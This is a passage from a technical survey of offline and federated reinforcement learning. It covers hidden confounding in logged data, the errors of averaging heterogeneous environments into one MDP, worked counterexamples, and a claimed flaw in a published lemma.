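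For this log, the ranges don't overlap if the analyst assumes a Γ below about 2.5. An analyst who ruled out loggers with more than 2.5 times the usual odds as implausible would wrongly conclude that a is better. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if its range is narrow and collecting data that resolve the confounding if it is wide. That advice depends on the choice of Γ, which the analyst can't check from the log.

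### Identical data, different values

Kausik and colleagues study many-step problems in which the hidden variable is memoryless, meaning that it is drawn afresh at each step. They assume that it affects the next state and the loggers' actions but not the reward directly. This setting differs from a fixed environment, except when an episode has only one decision, as in the two examples above.

Their Theorem 1 constructs two such processes that produce identical data and yet assign different values to the same policy. Each has a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0, and a hidden variable u with two values. In a simple version of the construction, action 1 leads to the good state when u = 2 and to the bad state when u = 1. The processes differ in how often u = 2 occurs and in how the loggers respond to it:

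| With ε = 0.1 | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often u = 2, so that action 1 works | 60% | 40% |
| Loggers choose action 1 when u = 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Loggers choose action 1 when u = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Action 1's share of the log | 48% | 48% |
| Logged success rate of action 1 | 50% | 50% |
| True success rate of always choosing action 1 | 60% | 40% |

The effects of action 2 also match in the two logs. In process 1 the loggers tend to avoid action 1 when it would work, which exactly hides that it works more often. Over H steps, always choosing action 1 is worth H(½ + ε) in process 1 and H(½ − ε) in process 2, a difference of 2εH. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the values are 6 and 4, and Γ is only about 1.6. Any estimate computed from the log is the same for both processes, so it is wrong by at least εH in one of them, however many records there are. If ε is close to ½, the two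 values differ by almost H, but then Γ grows roughly with H². Without some limit on Γ, the data barely constrain the value of such a policy.

Theorem 2 concerns fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating the value of a given policy from a log. The method works backward from the last step, fitting the value of each state and action to the logged reward plus the estimated value of what follows. If Γ = 1 + ε (this ε measures the loggers' dependence on u, unlike the one above), the method's error is at most of order εH², even with infinite data. The error can grow with the square of H because confounding can distort the probability of each next state by a factor of up to Γ. This can add an error at each step of up to about ε times the reward still to come, and these errors sum to about εH²/2 over H steps. With Γ = 1.1 and eight steps, the bound allows an overestimate of up to 3.4,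 when the largest possible return is 8.

The lower bound on the error in Theorem 1 grows with H, and the upper bound in Theorem 2 grows with H². The theorems don't determine how fast the worst-case error of fitted Q-evaluation grows between these two rates.

A cautious analyst may prefer a lower bound on a policy's value. Kausik and colleagues analyse two ways to compute one:

- Confounded fitted Q-evaluation, which they adapt from a 2021 method by Bruns-Smith, searches at every step for the logging policy that would make the evaluated policy look worst while still fitting the data and Γ. Theorem 3 shows that this lower bound is also within order εH² of the true value.
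- Their own method searches for the worst transition probabilities instead. If the true probabilities are the same at every step, it can require its candidates to be the same too, which rules out some impossible worst cases. Theorem 4 proves that the bound is at least as tight as the one from confounded fitted Q-evaluation, and Theorem 5 that its estimate from a finite log converges to the bound from infinite data.

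They tested both on a 16-square grid with eight steps, for values of Γ from 1 to 50. Their method's bound was as tight or tighter in every square. They also trained a policy to raise the lower bound. From squares too far from the goal to reach it in time, this policy moved toward a safe corner, and its guaranteed value was higher than the logging policy's true value.

None of these theorems covers an environment that stays fixed for several steps. If u in the Theorem 1 example stayed the same for a whole trajectory, action 1 would always work in 60% of trajectories in process 1 and in 40% in process 2. Long trajectories would then distinguish the two processes, so Theorem 1's conclusion no longer follows. A persistent hidden variable can also push the error above the upper limits, because fitted Q-evaluation can then be very inaccurate even if Γ = 1. With only one decision (H = 1), a fixed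 variable and a redrawn one are equivalent, and the two processes are another case in which the better choice can't be determined from the data.

### Delphic uncertainty

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, study a context that stays fixed throughout each episode. They consider every "compatible world" instead of asking the analyst for a value of Γ. A compatible world is a set of hidden contexts, with their frequencies, rewards, transitions and a logging policy, that would reproduce the probability distribution of the logged trajectories. In the Simpson example, the coin-tossing loggers and the context-aware loggers belong to two different compatible worlds. The paper gives a similar example of two worlds with different best actions.

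If w denotes a compatible world and Q the estimated value of an action, the variance of Q splits into three parts:

Var(Q) = E_w[ aleatoric + epistemic ] + Var_w( E[Q | w] ).

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from estimating a world's parameters from limited data. The last term is the variance between worlds, which the researchers call delphic uncertainty, after the ambiguity of oracles. Infinite data would remove the epistemic part, but worlds compatible with the data would still differ.

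Their algorithm trains several neural networks, each of which models one possible world. Each network infers a hidden context from a whole trajectory, then predicts the logger's actions and the return given that context. The networks differ in architecture and in their starting assumptions about the context. The algorithm then estimates the learned policy's value in each world and subtracts a multiple of the variance across worlds from the value that conservative Q-learning uses. A small set of networks may miss worlds that matter, so agreement among them does not prove that the log is free of confounding.

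Penalizing disagreement can help when some actions are more ambiguous than others, because it steers the learner away from them. It doesn't help in the Simpson example, where the value of a is 0.74 or 0.50 depending on the world, and the value of b is 0.36 or 0.60. The variances are equal, so the penalty lowers both actions equally and a stays ahead. The penalty also can't identify which world is real.

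Pace and colleagues first used a simulator of sepsis patients in intensive care. The logging policy used each patient's diabetes status, which was hidden from the learner. The estimated delphic uncertainty did not shrink with more data, and it rose as the logging policy relied more on diabetes status. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. As the confounding grew, conservative Q-learning got worse, while their method lost less performance.

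They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, where the task was to choose vasopressors and fluids. To create confounding from a known source, they removed variables such as age, weight and diagnoses from the learner's data, but used them to estimate how well each policy would do. The table gives some of these estimates, where higher is better. Its Γ is the largest ratio between an action's probabilities in two contexts, so it isn't comparable with Kausik and colleagues' odds-based Γ, although both equal 9 in the Simpson example.

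| Variables hidden from the learner | Γ | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty brings no gain when confounding is weak, but it gains 2 to 6 points over conservative Q-learning in the three strongly confounded rows. Hiding variables also removes information that the learner could use, so confounding doesn't explain the whole fall from 68.2 to 59.3. The records also lack factors such as social circumstances and parts of the patients' medical history. The estimates correct only for the variables that the researchers removed themselves, so any confounding from unrecorded factors remains in them. In a blind test on simulated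 patients, six clinicians compared treatments from the delphic method and from conservative Q-learning with those from imitation. Pace and colleagues take the rankings as further support for their method.

### Worst cases and outside information

Later work has mostly followed the idea of preparing for the worst case. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) looks for "sharp" bounds, the narrowest that the data and an assumed limit on confounding allow. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume no limit at all. Write π̄(a | s) for how often the loggers chose a in state s, r_min for the lowest possible reward and γ for the discount factor. Their lower bound on the value of an action is

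Q(s, a) = π̄(a | s) [ r̄(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, ·) ] + (1 − π̄(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_s′ max Q(s′, ·) ].

The bound for an action uses the averages in the log where the loggers chose that action, and the lowest reward and worst next state where they chose another. For the Simpson log this gives 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 for a and 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for b. Both guarantees are correct, but a method that maximizes the guarantee still chooses a.

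Li and colleagues tested the idea on twelve Atari games by masking part of the screen. In Pong, an expert player with the full screen hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent learns that shots to the centre are good in general. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04, and standard deep Q-learning from the same demonstrations averaged about 0.1.

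Much of the gap in this result may reflect how fast the methods learn rather than confounding. A standard learner that collected its own data with the masked screen, and so faced no confounding, reached only 0.13, and the researchers report that it began to improve after three times as many training steps. Their theory also assumes that the hidden variable is redrawn at every step, whereas an opponent's position carries over from step to step.

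Choosing b in the Simpson example takes information that the pooled log lacks. One source is an instrument, a recorded variable that influences the loggers' choice, is unrelated to the hidden variable, and affects outcomes only through the choice. Suppose that on randomly chosen days a reminder leads the loggers to switch from a to b in a tenth of all episodes, in easy and hard environments alike. The average return on those days is 0.56 instead of 0.55. Dividing the gain of 0.01 by the tenth of episodes that changed gives 0.1, exactly the advantage of b. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to long decision processes and combines it with pessimism. Its guarantees also assume memoryless confounders, so they don't cover an environment that stays fixed over several steps.

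Recorded variables called proxies can also carry information about the hidden one, as a glucose reading does about diabetes. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies to correct the reward estimate in a setting where the context can persist. They don't correct the transition probabilities, which remain averages under the loggers' data weights, so their model can still mispredict which state an action leads to.

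Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies with data from several sources, and warn that pooling data from different regions or periods can distort the estimated effects of actions. Their method determines which parts of the decision process the sources share with the environment where the policy will run, and estimates each part from a source where it can be identified. With one decision per episode and simple linear models, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N records, the usual rate without confounding. The method needs a label showing which source each record came from, and a pooled log no longer has that label.

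## Error from joining steps taken in different environments

When the loggers' choices don't depend on the environment, pooling gives the right average reward for a single decision. This guarantee fails once there is a second step. The average MDP's optimal policy can then do worse than a simple alternative in every real environment, even if the loggers choose actions uniformly at random and record unlimited data.

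### Safe, go or detour

Take two equally likely environments and a starting state with three actions.

- "Safe" pays 0.2 and ends the episode.
- "Go" pays nothing. In environment 1 it leads to a state X, and in environment 2 it ends the episode.
- "Detour" costs 1. In environment 2 it leads to X, and in environment 1 it ends the episode.

X offers a single action, which pays 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2 and ends the episode. The loggers pick each of the three starting actions a third of the time, whatever the environment. A log of 2,400 episodes then looks like this:

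| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose safe | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Chose go | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Reached X after go | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Chose detour | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Reached X after detour | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Average reward at X | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the pooled column, go reaches X half the time and the average reward at X is 0.5, so go has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the average MDP. The next table compares the average MDP's values with the real ones.

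| | Safe | Go | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in environment 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Value in environment 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged value J | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Value in the average MDP | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The optimal policy of the average MDP chooses go and earns nothing in either environment. Choosing safe earns 0.2 in both. Because safe is the best policy for each environment, the whole loss comes from the averaging.

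The average MDP overvalues go by 0.25 and undervalues detour by the same amount. As in the hospital example, the errors cancel for the loggers' own mixture of actions, which is worth −0.1.

Good coverage does not prevent this error. If the loggers had never taken the detour, every record at X would have come from environment 1, and the average MDP would have correctly valued go at 0. The detour is a bad action, and its records distort the estimated value of go. The average MDP values go above safe once the detour supplies more than 40% of the records at X.

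Pessimism helps only while the log is small. Suppose a method subtracts 2/√n from the value of an action with n records. This lowers safe and go equally at the first step, but go also loses half of the penalty at X. In a log of 900 episodes with the same proportions, the penalised values are 0.085 for safe and 0.077 for go, so the method correctly chooses safe. With 2,400 episodes, they are 0.129 and 0.144, so it switches to go.

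### An environment redrawn at every step

The error arises because the average MDP in effect draws a new environment at every step. Zhu and Gong (2024) point this out in *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments* for agents that learn together while each acts in its own environment. They contrast an averaged environment, where one of the environments is selected anew after every transition, with a "mixture" environment, where one is selected at the start and used for all the transitions that follow.

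Under go in the average MDP, the first step draws environment 1 half the time, and the episode moves to X. At X there is another draw, and half the time it is environment 2, where X gives a reward of 1. The entire value of 0.25 therefore comes from the quarter of episodes that begin in environment 1 and finish in environment 2, which no real episode does.

In a single MDP, a learner can safely join any logged route into X to any logged continuation from X. This is one way offline reinforcement learning finds policies better than anything in the log. With hidden environments, the route into X is evidence about the environment, and joining the steps discards that evidence. The test for hidden environments would detect this problem immediately, because the reward at X is always 0 after go and always 1 after the detour.

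For go, the error has a simple form, because half the records at X come from each environment:

J(go) − value of go in the average MDP = Cov_c( P_c(X | go), r_c(X) ) = 0 − ½ × ½ = −¼.

With context-aware loggers, the error came from a covariance between the loggers' choices and the rewards. Here it comes from a covariance between the environments' responses to an action and the rewards. The average MDP overvalues a route if its destination has lower rewards in the environments that allow the route than in the others, and undervalues it in the opposite case, as with the detour.

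Su and Petrik note that planning methods can't rely on a value function to give the value of being in a state when the model is unknown. X is worth 0 to an episode that arrived by go and 1 to one that arrived by the detour, so the estimate of 0.5 is wrong for both.

### Whole returns and Bellman backups

The error enters when a method replaces the rest of an episode with an estimate of what the next state is worth. This replacement is called a Bellman backup. When fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of a policy π, the backup is

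f_h(s, a) = average of [ r + f_{h+1}(s′, π(s′)) ] over the records of s and a at step h.

Half of the 800 records of go end the episode, and the other half lead to X, where the backup adds 0.5. But the rewards that followed were 0 in all 800 episodes.

A learner that averages whole returns by first action gets the true averaged values, which are 0.2 for safe, 0 for go and −0.5 for the detour. This works because each return comes from a single environment and the two environments appear equally often in the records for each first action. The method still requires context-blind loggers, and it would fail in the Simpson example.

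Whole returns have drawbacks too. If there were only one environment, a backup could use all 800 records at X to estimate the value of go, while the returns after go use only 400 of them. Returns also depend on what the loggers did next. Suppose X had a second action, "leave", which gave a reward of 0.3 in both environments, and the loggers chose it half the time. The average return after go would then be 0.075, although a policy that goes and then leaves is worth 0.15.

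To estimate that policy's value from returns, a learner has to select the episodes in which the loggers chose the same actions as the policy, or reweight the returns to the same effect (importance sampling). If the loggers pick at random among three actions at each of ten steps, on average only one episode in 59,049 matches a given policy throughout.

Averaging returns separately in each state is not enough either. At X, the original action has an average return of 0.5 because the average includes both routes, so it looks better than leaving, which returns 0.3. But after go, the original action always returns 0.

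### An error that grows with the episode

Theorem 6 of Kausik and colleagues shows how large the error of a backup can become over many steps. Their Theorem 2 shows that fitted Q-evaluation has no error when the loggers are context-blind and data is infinite. Theorem 6 keeps both conditions but lets the hidden variable depend on its past values.

The construction has a good state and a bad state, two actions, and a hidden variable that starts out "intact". Taking action 1 in the good state gives reward 1, and all other rewards are 0. While the variable is intact, action 1 always leads to the good state. The first use of action 2 breaks it for the rest of the episode, and from then on the next state is good with probability 1/H, whatever the action. Episodes start in the good state, and the logging policies choose each action with probability 1/2 at every step.

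A policy that always takes action 1 never breaks the hidden variable, so it earns 1 at every step and H in total. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates its value at no more than about 2 log₂ H + 9. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the true value is 1,000 and the estimate is at most about 29.

The backups go wrong because almost all the later records come from episodes in which the variable is already broken. It is still intact at step h only if the coin flip gave action 1 at every earlier step, which has probability 1/2^(h−1), or one in 1,024 at step 11. The remaining records of action 1 in the good state come from episodes that had returned there by chance and were about to leave again, so the method learns from them that the good state doesn't last.

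Poor coverage of single steps can't explain this, because the evaluated policy takes each action at most twice as often as the loggers do. The theorem also applies to any method whose estimate is never above that of fitted Q-evaluation, including confounded fitted Q-evaluation, which computes a lower bound. In this construction the bound is valid but gives almost no information about the policy.

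Kausik and colleagues' hidden variable changes in response to the actions, but a fixed environment can also produce an error of order H. In a modified version of the three-action example, an episode that reaches X stays there until the end and collects 0 per step in environment 1 or 1 per step in environment 2. With 11 steps, go has a value of 10/4 = 2.5 in the average MDP, the detour 1.5 and safe 0.2. But go actually earns 0 in both environments, while the detour earns −1 in environment 1 and 9 in environment 2, an average of 4. The average MDP's optimum therefore earns 4 less on average than the best single policy, and it earns less than safe in each environment. The overestimate for go and the shortfall both grow linearly with episode length.

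### A lower bound that does not hold

An average MDP can also arise when nobody pools records. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, study agents that must keep their data private, such as smart-home devices in different households. The agents' environments have the same reward function but different transition probabilities. In their algorithm QAvg, each agent updates its own table of action values, and a server regularly replaces all the tables with their average.

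QAvg provably converges to the optimal action values of an "imaginary environment", the prior-weighted average MDP with equal weights. If the server averages the Q-tables after every update, each update is exactly a Bellman backup in that MDP, so averaging the tables is enough to join steps taken in different environments.

Their Lemma 1 gives a reason to want this limit. Under the lemma, every policy's averaged value is at least as high as its value in the average MDP, from every starting state, so the optimal policy of the average MDP would have the highest guaranteed averaged value. In the three-action example, going has an averaged value of 0 but a value of 0.25 in the average MDP, which suggests that the bound can fail. However, the rewards in that example differ between the two environments, which the lemma's setting excludes.

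A smaller counterexample meets all the lemma's conditions. It has one action, and the only reward is 1 for being in a goal state. From there, the process moves to a dead end.

| | From s0 | From s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | to s1 | to the dead end |
| Environment 2 | to the dead end | to the goal |
| Average MDP | to s1 or the dead end, 50% each | to the goal or the dead end, 50% each |

Starting from s0, the agent never reaches the goal in either environment, so its value averaged over the two is 0. In the average MDP, it reaches the goal after two steps with probability ¼, so its value is γ²/4, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.2 rather than 0, so Lemma 1 is false.

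The mistake is in one line of the proof in the appendix. For a fixed policy, let P_i be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in environment i, and let R be the list of expected rewards. The k-th power of P_i contains the probabilities of moving between states in k steps. With n environments, the proof claims that

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (γP_i)^k R ≥ Σ_k ( γ (1/n) Σ_i P_i )^k R.

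The left side averages the powers and the right side takes powers of the average. For non-negative numbers the inequality is correct, because the average of several squares is never less than the square of their average. The proof explains the equalities around this line but gives no reason for the inequality, and it doesn't carry over to the entries of a matrix. With two environments and k = 2, the difference is

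½ (P_1² + P_2²) − ( ½ (P_1 + P_2) )² = ¼ (P_1 − P_2)².

Unlike the square of a number, the square of a matrix can have negative entries. In the counterexample, P_1 − P_2 is 1 for the move from s0 to s1 and −1 for the move from s1 to the goal, so the entry of ¼(P_1 − P_2)² for s0 to the goal is −¼, which is the error. If environment 1 contained both moves and environment 2 neither, that entry would be +¼ and the lemma would hold, with an averaged value of γ²/2. The average MDP's value can therefore be above or below the averaged value.

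If every episode started in s0, pooled data would not produce this error. Only environment 1 would reach s1, so weighting by the data would correctly make s1 lead to the dead end. The error can appear in a log only if something like the detour brings environment 2's episodes to s1. QAvg updates the whole table in every environment, so it gives both environments equal weight in s1 even if environment 2 never reaches it.

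Theorem 1 of Jin, Peng and colleagues, which shows that the best single policy can change with the starting state, depends on the fact left out of the lemma's proof. In their example, environment 2 never transitions from one state to the other, so a policy that starts in the first state can ignore environment 2 when it chooses an action in the second.

Neither the convergence result for QAvg nor Lemma 2 uses Lemma 1, so both are unaffected. Lemma 2 bounds the gap between the two values in both directions, by an amount that depends on how much the environments differ. The optimum of the average MDP therefore still maximises a lower bound on the averaged value, but a weaker one.

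Their experiments could not have revealed the mistake. In those that vary the difference between environments, each environment mixes one common process with random noise. The researchers scored the policies in the common process because the best policy for the real objective was too hard to compute. As the share of noise rose from 0 to 0.8, QAvg's score on randomly generated MDPs fell from 35.4 to 33.3. This suggests that averaging does modest harm when the environments are noisy copies of one another, but these experiments didn't compare averaged values with values in the average MDP.

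They also tested a version in which each agent trains alone and the server averages the finished tables once, so no table joins steps from different environments. In the three-action example, averaging these tables gives 0.2, 0 and −0.5, so this version would correctly choose safe. On a gridworld with a windy cliff, it scored 129.1, against 129.6 for regular averaging, a difference of about two standard errors. Unlike learning from pooled data, this version requires knowing which environment each experience came from.

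No correction of Lemma 1 appears to have been published. *Client Selection for Federated Policy Optimization with Environment Heterogeneity* (Xie and Song, 2023) restates the lemma for non-negative rewards, which the counterexample also has, and refers readers to the original proof. Its error bound for estimating a policy's value relies instead on its version of Lemma 2. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents QAvg as most effective when the environments are similar, and repeats an earlier warning that averaging conflicting action values can lead to poor policies.

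Other federated learning work, such as Zhu and Gong's, tries to maximize the averaged value directly. Their agents still share one value function, though, and the error left after training grows with the differences between environments. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, show that the best common policy may have to choose actions at random or change over time. In the discounted setting they study, a single MDP always has an optimal policy that does neither, so no choice of averaging weights can make an average MDP a reliable substitute for the real objective.

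## How large the gap can be, and when it vanishes

The environments in the examples so far differ greatly. In the safe, go and detour example, "go" always leads to X in one environment and never in the other. Hospitals or robots may differ by only a few percentage points, and the loss from averaging then has an upper limit that depends on how much they differ.

The heterogeneity ε measures that distance. It is the largest L1 distance between an environment's next-state probabilities and the average MDP's, over all environments, states, actions and steps. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each next state, so ε is 0 if the environments are identical and can't exceed 2. If ε = 0.02, moving at most 1% of the probability between next states, for each state, action and step, turns the average MDP into any of the environments. Rewards lie between 0 and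 1 and, unless stated otherwise, are the same in every environment.

### The loss in one environment

Let V̄(π) be the value of a policy π in the average MDP, and V̄_{h+1}(s′) what the average MDP predicts for the rest of the episode from state s′. If π takes action a in state s at step h, the average MDP's prediction for the next step is off in environment c by

δ_{c,h}(s) = Σ_s′ [ P_{c,h}(s′ | s, a) − P̄_h(s′ | s, a) ] V̄_{h+1}(s′).

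Only H − h rewards remain after step h, so the best and worst continuations differ in total reward by at most H − h. Moving ε/2 of the probability from one to the other changes the prediction by at most ε(H − h)/2.

The total error is the sum of these one-step errors along the path that π really takes in c. If d_{c,h}(s) is the probability that π is in state s at step h in environment c, then

V_c(π) − V̄(π) = Σ_h Σ_s d_{c,h}(s) δ_{c,h}(s).

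The probabilities d_{c,h}(s) add up to 1 at each step, which gives

|V_c(π) − V̄(π)| ≤ (ε/2) [ (H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 ] = εH(H − 1)/4.

Researchers call this the simulation lemma because it bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when a simulator's transitions are slightly wrong. The square of H appears because a transition error at any of the H steps can affect all the rewards that follow.

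A limit on the component gap follows directly. The average MDP may undervalue the best policy for environment c by up to εH(H − 1)/4 and overvalue its own optimal policy by the same amount. Its optimal policy can therefore lose at most

εH(H − 1)/2

in any environment. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 4.5 out of a possible return of 10. With ε = 0.02 it is 0.9. If the rewards also differ, by up to ρ between an environment and the average MDP, the limit rises by 2Hρ.

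The H² growth in the bound can actually occur. *Federated UCBVI* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in federated learning, a policy that is optimal for one agent can lose on the order of εH² for another.

### The loss on average

Write π_avg for the average MDP's optimal policy and π_best for the best single Markov policy. The averaged gap of π_avg splits exactly into three parts:

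J(π_best) − J(π_avg) = [ J(π_best) − V̄(π_best) ] + [ V̄(π_avg) − J(π_avg) ] − [ V̄(π_avg) − V̄(π_best) ].

The first bracket is how much the average MDP underestimates the value of the better policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the value of its own optimal policy. The last bracket is how much higher the optimal policy's value is than the better policy's in the average MDP, which can't be negative. The gap is therefore at most twice the largest mismatch |V̄(π) − J(π)| over all policies. The table applies this to three earlier examples. The two hospital treatments have equal value in the average MDP, so the hospital row is for a learner that picks treatment Y.

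| | Better policy undervalued by | Chosen policy overvalued by | Margin in the average MDP | Averaged gap | Twice the largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Safe, go and detour | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Simpson example | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The limit holds each time, but in the Simpson example it is almost five times the true gap. The wrong action there has a much higher value than the right one in the average MDP, and the larger that advantage is, the smaller the loss can be.

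A learner with a finite log also makes statistical errors. In Theorem A.1, Wang and colleagues combine the two for pessimistic value iteration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged gap of the learned policy is at most

C d^{3/2} H² √( log(4dHK/δ) / K ) + 2 max_π |V̄(π) − J(π)|,

where K is the number of pooled trajectories, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and C is a constant. More data shrinks the statistical term toward zero but leaves the second term unchanged.

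The examples above show that the gap does not vanish with unlimited data. Wang and colleagues introduce the theorem as showing this, but an upper limit can't show it. The theorem assumes that a single logging policy explored well and that next-state probabilities are linear in the features. Every environment can satisfy the linearity condition while the average MDP violates it, because the data weights change from state to state. This problem disappears if every state-action pair has its own feature, but d is then large.

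### Why small differences nearly cancel

The simulation lemma, applied to each environment separately, bounds the mismatch by εH(H − 1)/4. For the prior-weighted average MDP, which uses the fixed probabilities p(c), the bound is much lower when ε, the environments' distance from that MDP, is small.

Averaging the simulation lemma's formula over environments gives

J(π) − V̄(π) = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_c p(c) d_{c,h}(s) δ_{c,h}(s).

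In each state, the one-step errors of the different environments cancel, because Σ_c p(c) P_{c,h} is exactly P̄_h and so Σ_c p(c) δ_{c,h}(s) = 0. If π reached every state equally often in all environments, the whole sum would be zero. What remains comes from the differences in how often π reaches each state. Let d̄_h(s) be the probability of being in s at step h in the average MDP. Subtracting it changes nothing, because of the cancellation:

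J(π) − V̄(π) = Σ_h Σ_c p(c) Σ_s [ d_{c,h}(s) − d̄_h(s) ] δ_{c,h}(s).

Every term is now a product of two differences. The state probabilities start out equal and move apart by at most ε per step, so their L1 distance at step h is at most (h − 1)ε. The one-step error is still at most ε(H − h)/2. Therefore

|J(π) − V̄(π)| ≤ (ε²/2) Σ_h (h − 1)(H − h) = H(H − 1)(H − 2) ε²/12.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.02, the mismatch is at most 0.024, while the simulation lemma gives a bound of 0.45. Halving ε cuts the new bound to a quarter. But the new bound grows as H³, so it is lower than the simulation lemma's only when ε(H − 2) is below 3.

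In a small example, the error reaches this limit exactly. There are two equally likely environments, and in each the agent starts by choosing route A or B. Each route leads to a left or a right state, and the episode then ends either at a goal with reward 1 or at a dead end with reward 0.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A leads to the left state | 60% | 40% | 50% |
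| Route B leads to the left state | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Left state leads to the goal | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Right state leads to the goal | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Value of A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Value of B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Here ε = 0.2 and H = 3, so the mismatch is at most 3 × 2 × 1 × 0.04/12 = 0.02. The average MDP overvalues A and undervalues B by exactly this amount. In both environments, route A tends to lead to the state from which the goal is less likely, and the average MDP can't represent this.

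If the rewards also differ by up to ρ from their average, the mismatch can grow by H(H − 1)ερ/2, which is also a product of two differences.

### What skewed data weights add

Pooled logs produce the prior-weighted average MDP only if the data weights match p(c) everywhere. Let ω be the largest total difference, Σ_c |w_h(c | s, a) − p(c)|, over all states, actions and steps. The pooled next-state probabilities then differ from the prior-weighted ones by at most ωε in L1 distance. By the simulation lemma, this adds up to

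ωεH(H − 1)/4

to the mismatch. It is a first-order term in ε, because the errors no longer cancel fully. The table shows the resulting limits for ten-step episodes and two equally likely environments. In the last row, some state-action pairs have 60% of their records from one environment and 40% from the other, so ω = 0.2.

| Limit on the loss, out of 10 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In any one environment, with prior weights | 0.9 | 4.5 |
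| On average, with prior weights | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| On average, with weights of up to 60% and 40% | 0.23 | 2.1 |

At ε = 0.02, this mild skew raises the limit on the averaged gap almost fivefold.

If loggers choose actions based on which environment they are in, ω can be large no matter how similar the environments' transitions are. If the rewards also differ between environments, the skew adds an error of at most ωρ per step. In the Simpson example, ω is 0.8 and each reward is 0.3 from its average, so ωρ is 0.24, exactly the observed error.

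If the loggers are context-blind and a share m of all logged trajectories is in a given state at step h, the total difference in that state's weights is at most (h − 1)ε/m. With ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.16 at step 5 for a state that half the trajectories reach, and the extra error is again of order ε². For a state that only 5% reach, the bound is 1.6, close to the maximum of 2, so rare states can still have very uneven weights.

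Skewed weights can also improve the estimate. If the loggers had always taken route A, 60% of the records in the left state would come from environment 1. The pooled chance of reaching the goal from there would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. The chance from the right state would also be 48%, so the average MDP would value A correctly at 0.48.

### Discounted problems and federated learning

Most theory on averaging different environments comes from federated learning and mostly uses infinite-horizon discounted processes. For these processes, the same arguments bound the mismatch by γε/(2(1 − γ)²) using the simulation lemma and, with prior weights, by γ²ε²/(2(1 − γ)³).

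Lemma 2 of Jin, Peng and colleagues, an early result of this kind, bounds the mismatch by γκ₁/(1 − γ)², where κ₁ is the sum of all n environments' distances from the average. The bound therefore grows with the number of environments even if they are no further apart. Xie and Song restate the lemma with a weighted average of the distances, which removes this effect. The next table compares the bounds for five environments, each at a distance of 0.02 from the average, with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10.

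| Limit on the mismatch | Value |
|---|---|
| Lemma 2 of Jin, Peng and colleagues | 9.0 |
| Xie and Song's version | 1.8 |
| Simulation lemma | 0.9 |
| Second-order limit for prior weights | 0.16 |

QAvg converges to the optimum of the prior-weighted average MDP, so the last row applies to it. The second-order limit therefore partly replaces Lemma 1, which is false. In this case, QAvg's policy falls short of the best single policy by at most about 0.32 on average.

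These limits assume that the learner finds the average MDP's optimum exactly. Xie and Song also analyse agents that only approximately evaluate and improve a shared policy in each round. Their Theorem 10 limits the final loss in averaged value. For one common version of the algorithm, however, the coefficient of κ₁ is 2γ(γ² − γ + 1)/(1 − γ)⁴, or about 16,000 at γ = 0.9, so the guarantee is informative only if κ₁ is below about 0.0006. The mismatch contributes a much smaller term, 2γκ₁/(1 − γ)², which could be replaced by the second-order limit.

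Other federated papers use different measures of heterogeneity, so their numbers aren't directly comparable:

- Zhang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest distance between any two environments. They prove that the parameters each agent would learn in its own environment are close together when this distance and the differences in rewards are small. The result concerns parameters, so it doesn't directly limit the loss in return.
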